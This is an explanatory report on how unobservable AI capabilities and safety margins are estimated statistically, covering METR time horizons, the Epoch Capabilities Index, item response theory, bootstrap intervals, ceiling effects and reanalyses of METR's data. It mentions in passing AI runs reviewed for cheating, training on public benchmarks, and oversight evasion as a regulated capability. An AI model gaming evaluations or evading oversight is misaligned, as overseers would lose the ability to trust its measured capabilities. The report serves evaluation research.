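# Estimating AI capabilities and safety margins that cannot be observed directly, using several statistical models

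## What is being estimated and why it cannot be observed

The capability of an AI system is what it can do when it is well equipped and trying. Developers and regulators want to know it because many of them have set thresholds, which are levels of capability or rates of failure at which a developer has to add stronger protection. Capability cannot be observed directly, so evaluators test the system and estimate its capability from the results using a statistical model, a set of assumptions that turns data into an estimate. Reasonable models can give different estimates from the same results. Economists, climate scientists and epidemiologists also study quantities they cannot observe directly, and some of their methods can be applied to AI.

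In statistics, a latent quantity is one that people cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. A pupil's mathematical ability is an everyday example. If the pupil gets 31 of 40 exam questions right, the teacher observes that score and infers the pupil's ability from it, knowing that the same pupil might have scored 28 or 34 on another 40 questions from the same syllabus.

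College Board's *Understanding SAT Scores*, a guide to the American university entrance test, advises readers that a range represents a student's ability better than a single point does. It bases the range on how much the score would vary if the student sat the test again under identical conditions. The 2018 edition gives the range as 40 points either side of the total score, which runs from 400 to 1600. This range covers only chance variation between sittings, and no number of repeat sittings would show whether the SAT measures mathematical ability in the first place. The OECD, which runs the PISA tests of schoolchildren, treats a pupil's proficiency as a position on a scale that determines how likely the pupil is to answer any given question correctly. Its statisticians start by assuming that one scale is enough for each subject, then check that assumption against the data.

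In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) distinguish scoring from measuring. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is a score, and people accept it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how heat expands mercury. Suppose an AI system answers 47 of 60 questions correctly, and an evaluator claims from this data that its ability is 2.3 on some scale. The claim depends on the belief that the test measures this ability and that the scoring method converts answers into ability accurately. Truong and Koyejo call this belief the warrant, and most disagreements about AI capability are about warrants.

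### Scores, capabilities and propensities

A score can understate or overstate a capability. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Their running example is a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He will make mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the skill. Similarly, changing the prompt can raise an AI system's score considerably without changing the system.

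The opposite error is to mistake a coincidental success for capability. The vase expert may have memorised these particular vases, or may be sorting them by condition when the shabby ones happen to be the fakes. Harding and Sharadin give the real example of BERT, an early language system that did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, largely by using shallow rules. One such rule was to treat a conclusion as proven when it shared enough words with the premises. Researchers then wrote examples on which those rules gave the wrong answer, and BERT's performance dropped.

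Under their definition, an evaluator cannot observe capability even with a perfect test, because capability concerns what *would* happen if the system tried, and the evaluator sees only what happened under one set of conditions.

A propensity is how often an AI system does something in given conditions, regardless of what it is able to do. A system may be able to write a convincing lie but almost never do so. This distinction now appears in regulation. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which sets out commitments for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI, lists 14 capabilities, including skill at evading human oversight, and 10 propensities, including discriminatory bias, as possible sources of large-scale risk.

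Propensities need their own mathematics. With capability, more is never worse for success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that a tendency can do harm by being too weak or too strong. One of their test items offers $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance, or $500 with a 1% chance. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless system takes the long shot and a timid one takes the sure $10, so only a system somewhere between the two gets it right. They write the probability of success as

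P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ))

where θ is the system's propensity, L and U are the lower and upper limits of the band that suits the item, a sets how sharply success falls off at the edges, and σ is the logistic curve, which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. The factor A scales the peak so that a system in the middle of the band succeeds with probability 1. If too much of the trait can never hurt, U goes to infinity, the last factor becomes 1, and what remains is a standard model for capability.

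Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push AI systems towards one pole or the other on four traits, and found that a propensity estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either alone. However, the limits L and U are judgements. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended the method to 28 traits, with one AI system writing items to a specified band and a second rating them blind. The two agreed exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 items and to within one level at both ends on 83.2%, though one level is a sizeable difference on a seven-level scale.

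### An evaluation is an inference

Anyone who reports a benchmark score as evidence of capability assumes something about what capability is. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should state that assumption, which they call a theory of capability, before they report a number. The most common theory treats each result as a true score plus random error, so the evaluator averages the results and every question counts the same. Item response theory instead estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, so two systems with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates. A third theory describes capability as a list of separate skills, and a fourth links those skills in a network where some depend on others.

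Jo and Wilson applied all four to the same results, from seven fairly small open AI systems on eight tasks. The rankings from simple averaging and item response theory mostly agreed, but the estimates sometimes differed. One system was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but item response theory gave it a lower ability on sarcasm because those questions were easier. Social reasoning scores also depended on the method. Under the plain list of skills, only weak social reasoning could explain bad results on a film recommendation task. The network version also included world knowledge, which could explain much of the poor performance, so it gave the same systems markedly higher social reasoning scores.

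All four theories come from the study of human test-takers, and they share an assumption that fits AI badly, namely that errors are random and cancel out. Jo and Wilson write a more realistic version of the simple theory:

observed result = true score + effect of phrasing + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

The three middle terms are systematic. If an evaluator words every question in a style that a system handles poorly, a longer test in the same style will have the same error.

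Some researchers will reply that a benchmark is an engineering aid, and that a quick average is good enough if it tracks what developers care about. Jo and Wilson accept such uses as legitimate but still want the assumptions stated. A quick average is probably good enough for a team choosing between two training runs. A safety threshold requires more, because the decision depends on where the system stands on a scale as well as on which of two systems scored higher.

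The latent quantity may not exist. Truong and Koyejo describe network theories from psychology in which the items influence one another and no single ability lies behind the answers. "Reasoning ability" is then just a convenient summary of the pattern. Data often cannot show whether the answers come from such a network or from a real ability. If there is no such ability, an estimate of capability can still be useful for prediction, but the phrase "the true value" needs some care.

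### The safety margin

The safety margin is the distance between the threshold and the system's capability:

M = T − C

The safety margin is M = T − C, where C is the system's capability and T is the threshold, on the same scale, above which the system needs stronger protection. A positive M means the system is still below that threshold. C might be a capability index, which pools many benchmarks into one score, or a time horizon, which is the length of task the system will probably complete. For a dangerous failure, C is the failure rate and T is the highest acceptable rate.

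Both terms are uncertain, but people tend to forget this about T because it looks like a written rule. The rule usually describes a harm in words. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, for example, refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" who want chemical or biological weapons. Someone has to work out what benchmark score or task length corresponds to that harm, and the answer depends on the attackers and the defences as much as on the AI system.

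Suppose an evaluator estimates C at 60 with a standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) of 5, and T at 80 with a standard error of 10. The estimated margin, M, is 20. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, so the standard error of M is √(5² + 10²), or about 11. A 95% interval for the margin runs from about −2 to 42, so C may already exceed T. An evaluator who treated T as exactly 80 would have reported an interval of 10 to 30, which is entirely above zero.

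The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* uses "safety margin" in a different sense. It requires developers to include a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for tests that failed to draw out the system's full capability, the accuracy of similar past assessments, later gains in capability, and safeguards that stop working. The code gives no formula for this margin. One way to connect the two senses is to read the code's margin as a minimum size for M, so the estimated distance has to be bigger than the errors the developer can foresee.

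### What a 95% interval covers

If evaluators could repeat the evaluation many times with fresh data, and the statistical model were correct, 95% of the 95% confidence intervals they computed would contain the true value. Statisticians call this percentage the coverage, and it is a property of the procedure that produces the intervals. Any single interval either contains the true value or doesn't, and the method doesn't assign a probability to either.

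A Bayesian credible interval is a range that has a stated probability of containing the value, which is how most readers interpret any interval. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. The 95% credible interval contains 95% of the updated distribution, so the value has a 95% chance of lying inside it, given the prior and the model.

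Confidence intervals and Bayesian intervals are often nearly the same. If an AI system passes 60 of 100 tasks, a standard confidence interval for its success rate is about 50% to 69%, and a Bayesian who starts by treating every rate as equally likely gets the same range. If the prior instead counts as much as 100 earlier tasks with 30 passes, the Bayesian interval is about 38% to 52%. The prior matters a great deal when there are few data, and tests of the most dangerous capabilities tend to have few.

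Either kind of interval can be too narrow when the model is wrong. Suppose the 100 tasks consist of 20 tasks in five near-identical versions each, and the system passes or fails all five versions together. The usual calculation, which treats the 100 results as independent, gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, but the correct margin is about 21. An interval labelled 95% would then contain the true value only about 62% of the time.

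These estimates have two kinds of uncertainty. Sampling uncertainty comes from having limited data, assuming the statistical model is correct. Structural uncertainty is about which statistical model is correct. More data reduces sampling uncertainty but may not reduce structural uncertainty. For example, if a clumsy prompt format lowers a system's score by five points on every test, an evaluator who runs 10,000 independent tasks will get an interval of about plus or minus one point, centered about five points below the score the system would get with a better format. Published intervals mostly describe sampling uncertainty.

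The width of an uncertainty interval depends partly on what is being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, compares 22 language systems and distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the intervals are wider for the population because the benchmark's questions are then only a sample, and some pairs of systems that differ clearly on the fixed questions do not differ clearly on the population. A more elaborate statistical model narrowed the intervals again, but it required further assumptions, and the narrower intervals are reliable only if those assumptions hold. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of them.

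### Quantities that come to light later, and quantities that never do

A weather forecaster who gives a range for tomorrow's temperature can check it the next day, and a pollster can compare an estimate with the vote count on election night. After a few hundred such forecasts, anyone can check whether the 95% ranges contained the true value 95% of the time, and widen them if they contained it less often.

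Unlike an election forecast, an estimate of an AI system's capability can never be checked against the true value. Evaluators can eventually observe the system's score on next month's test and the number of failures that people detect in its next million uses, but not the ability behind the score or the failure rate in conditions that have not yet arisen. Estimates of economic growth are an intermediate case. Statisticians revise the early figures as fuller records arrive, but the last revision is still an estimate. Success is also stronger evidence about capability than failure. A system that reliably performs a dangerous task, without luck or memorised answers, has shown that it can, whereas one that fails may be incapable, or the evaluator may have prompted it badly.

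This report uses several statistical models because the true value cannot be observed, so nobody can test the models against it and keep only the best. All of them must estimate the same quantity for the same AI system. Jo and Wilson warn that scores from different theories of capability describe different things and are not directly comparable. An average accuracy and an item-response ability therefore cannot go into one interval until someone has translated both into a common target, such as the chance of success on a stated kind of task.

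## How test results become a capability estimate

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, expresses a system's capability as a time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system has a stated chance of completing, usually 50%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many existing benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both organisations fit an S-shaped curve to test results, but METR judges a task's difficulty by timing people on it, while Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the AI systems' scores.

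METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its estimates, explains that a two-hour time horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by the time a person takes. It does not mean that the AI system can work alone for two hours, although people often read it that way. A system that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than the person did. Short tasks do not add up to a long one, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

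### Timing the tasks on people

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can grade them automatically. The longest take people roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. METR times a task by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. In a METR note on the method's limits, one of the original paper's main authors estimates that ordinary averages would make the task times about 25% longer.

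METR leaves failed human attempts out of its estimates of how long tasks take, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. But if someone gives up after six hours, the task would have taken them more than six hours. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including failures raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. Another error overstates the time horizons. METR's contractors start each task without knowing the project, as a freelancer or new hire would, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows it.

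Timing people gets harder as the tasks get longer. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January. The enlarged collection included 31 tasks longer than eight hours, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

### Fitting the curve

METR first tries out tools and settings for the AI system on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the system six times on each task in a separate, larger set, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Earlier evaluations used about eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits this curve to the passes and failures:

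p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and p is the AI system's probability of success. The two unknowns are h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside the logistic function σ is zero, so p is one half.

METR's software estimates h and β by searching for the pair of values that makes the observed results most probable. Suppose the system fails an eight-hour task. The probability of that failure would be 75% if h were 2 hours and β were 0.8, but only 50% if h were 8 hours, so the failure favours the shorter horizon. A pass on the same task would favour the longer one. The software combines such evidence from more than a thousand runs.

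The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the logistic curve reaches 80% when the expression inside it equals log 4. Setting β(log h − log t) equal to log 4 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A hypothetical system with h = 2 hours and β = 0.8 has an 80% horizon of 120 minutes × (1/4)^1.25, or about 21 minutes. For 99% success, 1/99 replaces 1/4, and the horizon falls to about 23 seconds.

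METR does not report 99% horizons. To do so, it would need about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, and almost none of them could be broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect system would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

METR's original paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. The gap can be much wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for that model, a factor of nearly 11, which implies a β of about 0.58.

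A low β may partly result from the formula itself. The curve has only two unknowns, so it cannot bend separately at its top and bottom, and better results on long tasks can change its predictions for short ones. The table compares the invented system with an improved version whose fitted values are h = 3 hours and β = 0.6.

| Human time for the task | Success with h = 2 h, β = 0.8 | Success with h = 3 h, β = 0.6 |
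|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 93% | 90% |
| 30 minutes | 75% | 75% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 56% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 36% |
| 80% horizon | 21 minutes | 18 minutes |

The improved version is better at long tasks, yet its 80% horizon is shorter. It might really have become worse at five-minute tasks, or the curve might have flattened to fit the new successes on eight-hour tasks. The METR note recommends a more flexible curve when there are enough tasks to fit one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits such a curve and finds that task difficulty for AI systems barely rises as the time humans need goes from 2 to 30 minutes.

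For tasks near a system's horizon, the 50% success rate mostly reflects the share of tasks the system can do, and luck on each attempt matters much less. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

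### Resampling the tasks to get an interval

Runs on the same task tend to give similar results, so six runs provide much less information than six separate tasks would. Tasks can also resemble one another. METR groups related tasks into families, and a system that can do one task in a family can often do the others. An interval calculated as if every run were independent would be far too narrow, like the one for the 20 tasks in five near-identical versions.

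METR allows for this with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary with different data by drawing repeatedly from the data in hand. It works as follows:

1. Draw task families at random until there are as many as in the real collection, putting each one back after drawing it. Some families come up several times and others not at all.
2. Within each family, draw tasks in the same way.
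3. Within each task, draw the AI system's attempts in the same way.
4. Fit the curve to the resulting data and record h.
5. Repeat all this many times. The 95% interval runs from the value of h that 2.5% of the repeats fall below to the value that 2.5% of them exceed.

Reproducing METR's full analysis takes about 300,000 curve fits, most of them to calculate the intervals around its estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate is 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the METR note, the organisation means those limits seriously, and the writer has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

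The same draw of tasks can be used for two AI systems at once. If a draw contains unusually easy tasks, both horizons go up, so the comparison between them is somewhat more precise than either estimate alone. Even so, according to the METR note, there is little sense in asking whether a new system is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

The bootstrap measures sampling uncertainty, which here comes mostly from which tasks happened to be in the collection. It treats the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler added the uncertainty in those times, the intervals grew by a modest 14%, but this calculation assumes that the timing errors are unrelated from task to task. If METR's contractors were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

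The interval also applies only to the kind of work in the collection. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when AI systems had to operate a computer using images of the screen, partly because they interpret such images poorly.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's curve has the same form as a standard model in item response theory. In the two-parameter version, a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly is

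P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the pupil's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker pupils from stronger ones. METR's formula is the same with log h as the ability, log t as the difficulty and β as the discrimination. METR knows the difficulty in advance because it has timed people. Exam designers usually estimate it from the answers: if only the strongest pupils get a question right, the question is hard. They identify the strongest pupils from the same answers, so they have to estimate all the abilities and difficulties at once.

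Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, applied this idea to whole benchmarks. Each AI system has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A system far below a benchmark's difficulty scores close to zero, or about 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions. A system far above it scores close to 100%. In between, the score rises with capability at a rate set by the slope. The Epoch Capabilities Index is Epoch AI's public version of this method.

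The method needs only existing test scores. Ho and colleagues used scores for around 200 AI systems on around 40 benchmarks. Many of those systems have no benchmarks in common, because developers stop reporting results on a benchmark once it becomes too easy. Systems tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two.

Suppose there are two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both with a slope of 1. System X took only the easy one and scored 50%. System Z took only the hard one and scored 73%. System Y took both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one.

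- X scored 50%, so its capability equals the difficulty of the easy benchmark. Call that point 0.
- The logistic curve reaches 88% at about 2, so Y's capability is 2.
- The curve reaches 27% at about −1, so Y is 1 unit below the difficulty of the hard benchmark, which must therefore be 3.
- The curve reaches 73% at about 1, so Z is 1 unit above that, at 4.

Z is therefore 4 units more capable than X, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark. Based on the same estimates, Z would score about 98% on the easy benchmark and X about 5% on the hard one, which an evaluator could check by running the tests.

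The comparison between X and Z depends entirely on Y. If Y had seen some of the easy benchmark's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 73%, then Y's capability would be 1, the hard benchmark's difficulty 2, and Z's capability 3. The gap between X and Z would shrink by a quarter, even though both were tested correctly. Real data contain many linking systems, so one bad score distorts the estimates less. The problem is more serious if developers generally train their systems to do well on popular benchmarks, because then many of the links are wrong in the same direction. Ho and colleagues list such training among the limits of their method.

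Placing the easy benchmark at 0 was arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would not change the differences between them, so the predicted scores would stay the same. The size of the unit is arbitrary too. Multiplying all the capabilities and difficulties by 20 and dividing the slopes by 20 gives the same predictions. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ only in their zero point and unit, so 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature.

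Published rates of AI progress depend heavily on the unit used. Ho and colleagues found that the best AI systems improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The public index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The two rates cover different periods, but most of the gap between them comes from the units. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is comparable with the public index's rate only if both use the same units.

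The zero is arbitrary, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 80. Treating two ten-point gains as equal also depends on using the logistic curve. An analyst could stretch the top half of the scale, change the shape of the curve to compensate, and predict exactly the same test results. A time horizon has a more meaningful unit because an hour of a skilled person's work is defined independently of the test. METR hires people to do the tasks to measure how long they take.

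A single capability number doesn't show how a system's ability varies across kinds of work, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. If one system is stronger at mathematics and another at programming, which one ranks higher on the index depends partly on how many benchmarks of each kind the analyst includes. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on the index, but neither met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

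### When an AI system outgrows the tasks

A test gives the most information about a system that passes some of it and fails some of it. In item response theory, if a benchmark has n independent questions of equal difficulty and a system answers a share p of them correctly, the standard error of its estimated ability is approximately

1 / (a × √(n × p × (1 − p)))

With 100 questions and a discrimination of 1, the ability estimate for a system that scores 50% has a standard error of 0.2 units. At 95% the standard error is 0.46, and at 99% it is about 1. At 100% the formula gives no finite value, because a perfect score is compatible with any sufficiently high ability. Statisticians call this loss of information at the top of a test a ceiling effect.

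METR's tasks began to run out in late 2025. The note by one of its authors says that the intervals had usually extended about a factor of 2 in each direction, and that they were becoming wider as systems approached the limits of the collection. METR's estimates for three Anthropic systems show the problem:

| AI system | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
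| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5 h to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from METR's original collection of tasks, and the other two come from the enlarged one. All three intervals extend much further above the estimate than below it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks a system can do and tasks it can't to bracket the system's capability. Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit.

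In the bootstrap, a few tasks can determine that limit. Suppose a collection has 100 task families, and the system's only failures on long tasks are in three of them. A random draw of 100 families will miss all three about 5% of the time, since 0.97^100 is about 0.05. In those draws the system seems to have passed every long task, and the fitted horizon rises sharply. The upper end of a 95% interval is the value that 2.5% of draws exceed, so these draws determine it. Long tasks are therefore much more useful than short ones for measuring the best systems. When METR enlarged its collection, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

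In May 2026, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Readers could not have learned this from the interval alone. The top of the Mythos Preview interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, compared with 13 times for Opus 4.6, so the newer estimate looks more precise. But a horizon estimate near or beyond the length of the longest tasks depends heavily on the curve keeping the same shape where there are few results to check it. Every bootstrap fit assumes that shape, so the interval does not account for the possibility that it is wrong.

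"At least 16 hours" therefore describes the result better than a point estimate with an interval. The lower limits are easier to trust than the upper ones because they rest on tasks the system completed, whereas a high upper limit may only reflect a shortage of difficult tasks. If a developer had set a safety threshold at 40 hours, METR's tests could not have ruled out that Mythos Preview had already crossed it.

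The ceiling also makes it hard to judge how fast AI is progressing. Lee notes that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier. The jump could have been a real acceleration or an accident of having few long tasks in the collection. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem when the best systems score nearly 100% on its benchmarks, although Epoch AI can add a harder benchmark without timing people on it.

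### METR's update of 20 November 2026

METR responded to the ceiling by adding longer tasks, and reported the results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public AI systems and focuses on capabilities that could speed up AI research. It uses time horizons and a new index, the MCI, and describes the index's statistical model in an appendix. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

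The new tasks made longer time horizons measurable. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, that recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about 40 hours, two and a half times the point at which METR's earlier measurements became unreliable. Faisal also gives the latest doubling time for the time horizon as about 3.6 months, compared with METR's earlier long-run estimate of six to seven months.

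Measuring how long people take requires more work when the tasks are longer. Three successful attempts at each of 30 tasks of 40 hours would require 3,600 hours of skilled work, not counting the time of anyone who gave up. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes the lengths of the new tasks as estimates. If METR overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks by 50%, the estimated horizon of a system that can do them would be too long by up to about 50%.

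METR also added tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers graded the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, though Newsroom America reports that newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another, AI systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

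These results are hard to put on the same scale as a time horizon. Fitting a time-horizon curve requires a pass or fail for each attempt and the time a human takes on each task. Someone has to decide where the bar is before a grade such as "borderline above the bar" can count as a pass or a fail, and two researchers may disagree about the same design. Item response theory can handle ordered grades, and some versions also estimate how strict each grader is, but those versions need many graded attempts. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

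## How much the answer depends on the chosen model

METR's 95% intervals account for the sampling of tasks, but not for errors in the fitted curve, the human completion times or the rules about which tasks count. Analysts reworked METR's data three times between March and November 2026, varying these choices to see how much the results changed.

METR did the first reanalysis itself after finding a mistake in its software, as Alexander Barry of METR describes in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). Until 3 March, the software subtracted a penalty that grew with β² when it searched for the values of h and β that made the test results most probable. Statisticians often use such penalties to keep a fit away from extreme values, a technique called regularisation. This penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, and for the strongest AI systems a shallower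 curve means a longer 50% horizon. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The published intervals had not allowed for this error, because every bootstrap fit contained the same penalty.

### A dozen curves for one AI system

Barry focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. That put it closest to the longest tasks in METR's collection, where the estimate depends most on assumptions.

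The logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. Suppose the curve gives a system a 99.9% chance of passing a one-minute task, and the system fails. The software scores each result by the logarithm of the probability the curve gave it, so this failure lowers the score by 6.9 points, while a failure on a task with even odds lowers it by only 0.7. The software can reduce the penalty by flattening the curve, which lowers the predictions for short tasks and raises them for very long ones. The collection has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to penalize the higher predictions.

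To show the effect, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

Barry then tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data. One keeps the logistic curve but gives every AI system the same slope. Another multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even a trivial task has some chance of failure. A Weibull curve, which comes from survival analysis, treats failure as a death and the length of the task as the age at death. Some methods assume no formula, such as a rolling average, which takes the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

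For Opus 4.6, the estimated time horizon varied across statistical models by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 2 at 80%. Most of the reasonable alternatives to METR's standard curve lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems, by up to 35%, and raised the 80% horizons, by up to 100%. If a developer's threshold concerned tasks that a system completes 80% of the time, the standard curve's lower estimate could make the safety margin look too large.

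### Testing the curves on held-out tasks

A close fit to the existing results is weak evidence for a curve, because a flexible enough curve can follow every accidental bump in them. Barry instead compared the curves by how well they predicted results that the fit had not used. The method is leave-one-family-out testing:

1. Remove one family of related tasks from one AI system's results.
2. Fit the curve to the remaining results.
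3. Use the curve to predict how often the system passes the removed tasks.
4. Compare the predictions with the real results.
5. Repeat for every family and every AI system, and average the errors.

Removing tasks one at a time would make the test too easy. Near-copies of the removed task would stay in the data, and a curve that followed them closely would seem to predict well.

The shared slope did best on both error measures Barry used, although several other curves came close. AI systems probably do differ in how quickly their success falls as tasks get longer, but estimating a separate slope for each system adds noise. With only about 230 tasks, that noise apparently outweighs the benefit of the extra detail. With a shared slope, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is roughly 8 hours 20 minutes.

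This result doesn't show that 8 hours 20 minutes is closer to the truth than 12 hours. The test averages the errors over all tasks and AI systems, and few of the tasks are as long as 8 hours. A curve can predict results on most tasks well and still be wrong at the end of the range, where Opus 4.6's horizon lies.

### Public tasks and uncertain task lengths

METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private. A developer could train an AI system on the public ones, deliberately or by accident, so an analyst could reasonably leave them out. Leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10%, up or down, for most systems, but cuts it by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, for Opus 4.6.

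Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five public AI research tasks that are mostly optimisation problems. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also good at other optimisation tasks. Barry suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. If so, the published interval already covers much of this effect, because some bootstrap draws also leave out most of RE-Bench.

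The interval does not account for errors in the human times. Barry estimated these errors by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing staff estimates with times that METR measured later. About 80% of individual timings are within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of the staff estimates are within a factor of 4.

Random errors in the recorded task times can make horizons too long. The tasks with the longest recorded times include more than their share of tasks whose times came out too high, just as the top scorers in an exam include more than their share of lucky guessers. If a system passes a task that METR recorded as 16 hours but that really takes 8, its horizon will be too long. As a simple check, Barry treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by 10% to 15%.

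Barry also used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". An analyst cannot take the errors out of the recorded times, but can add more errors, see what they do to the result, and work backwards. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the variance V of the errors already in the data, on a logarithmic scale.
2. Add further random errors with variance λV. At λ = 0 the data are unchanged, and at λ = 1 the total variance is twice what it was. Barry made 200 altered datasets for each value of λ.
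3. Calculate the time horizon from each dataset, and fit a trend of the form horizon(λ) = observed horizon × e^(kλ).
4. Extend the trend back to λ = −1, where the total variance would be V − V = 0. The corrected horizon is the observed horizon × e^(−k).

For Opus 4.6 with METR's standard curve, the corrected horizon is 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% lower than the uncorrected one. That implies a k of about 0.45, so doubling the variance of the errors would lengthen the horizon by about 57% on average. In the middle 95% of the simulated datasets, the effect ranged from no change to an increase of 150%.

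The last step is the hardest to check because no dataset has a λ below zero. A different type of trend line might fit the simulations equally well and give a different answer at λ = −1. Barry concludes that the errors could plausibly account for 25% to 40% of the Opus 4.6 estimate, but that for the best systems in general the share could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

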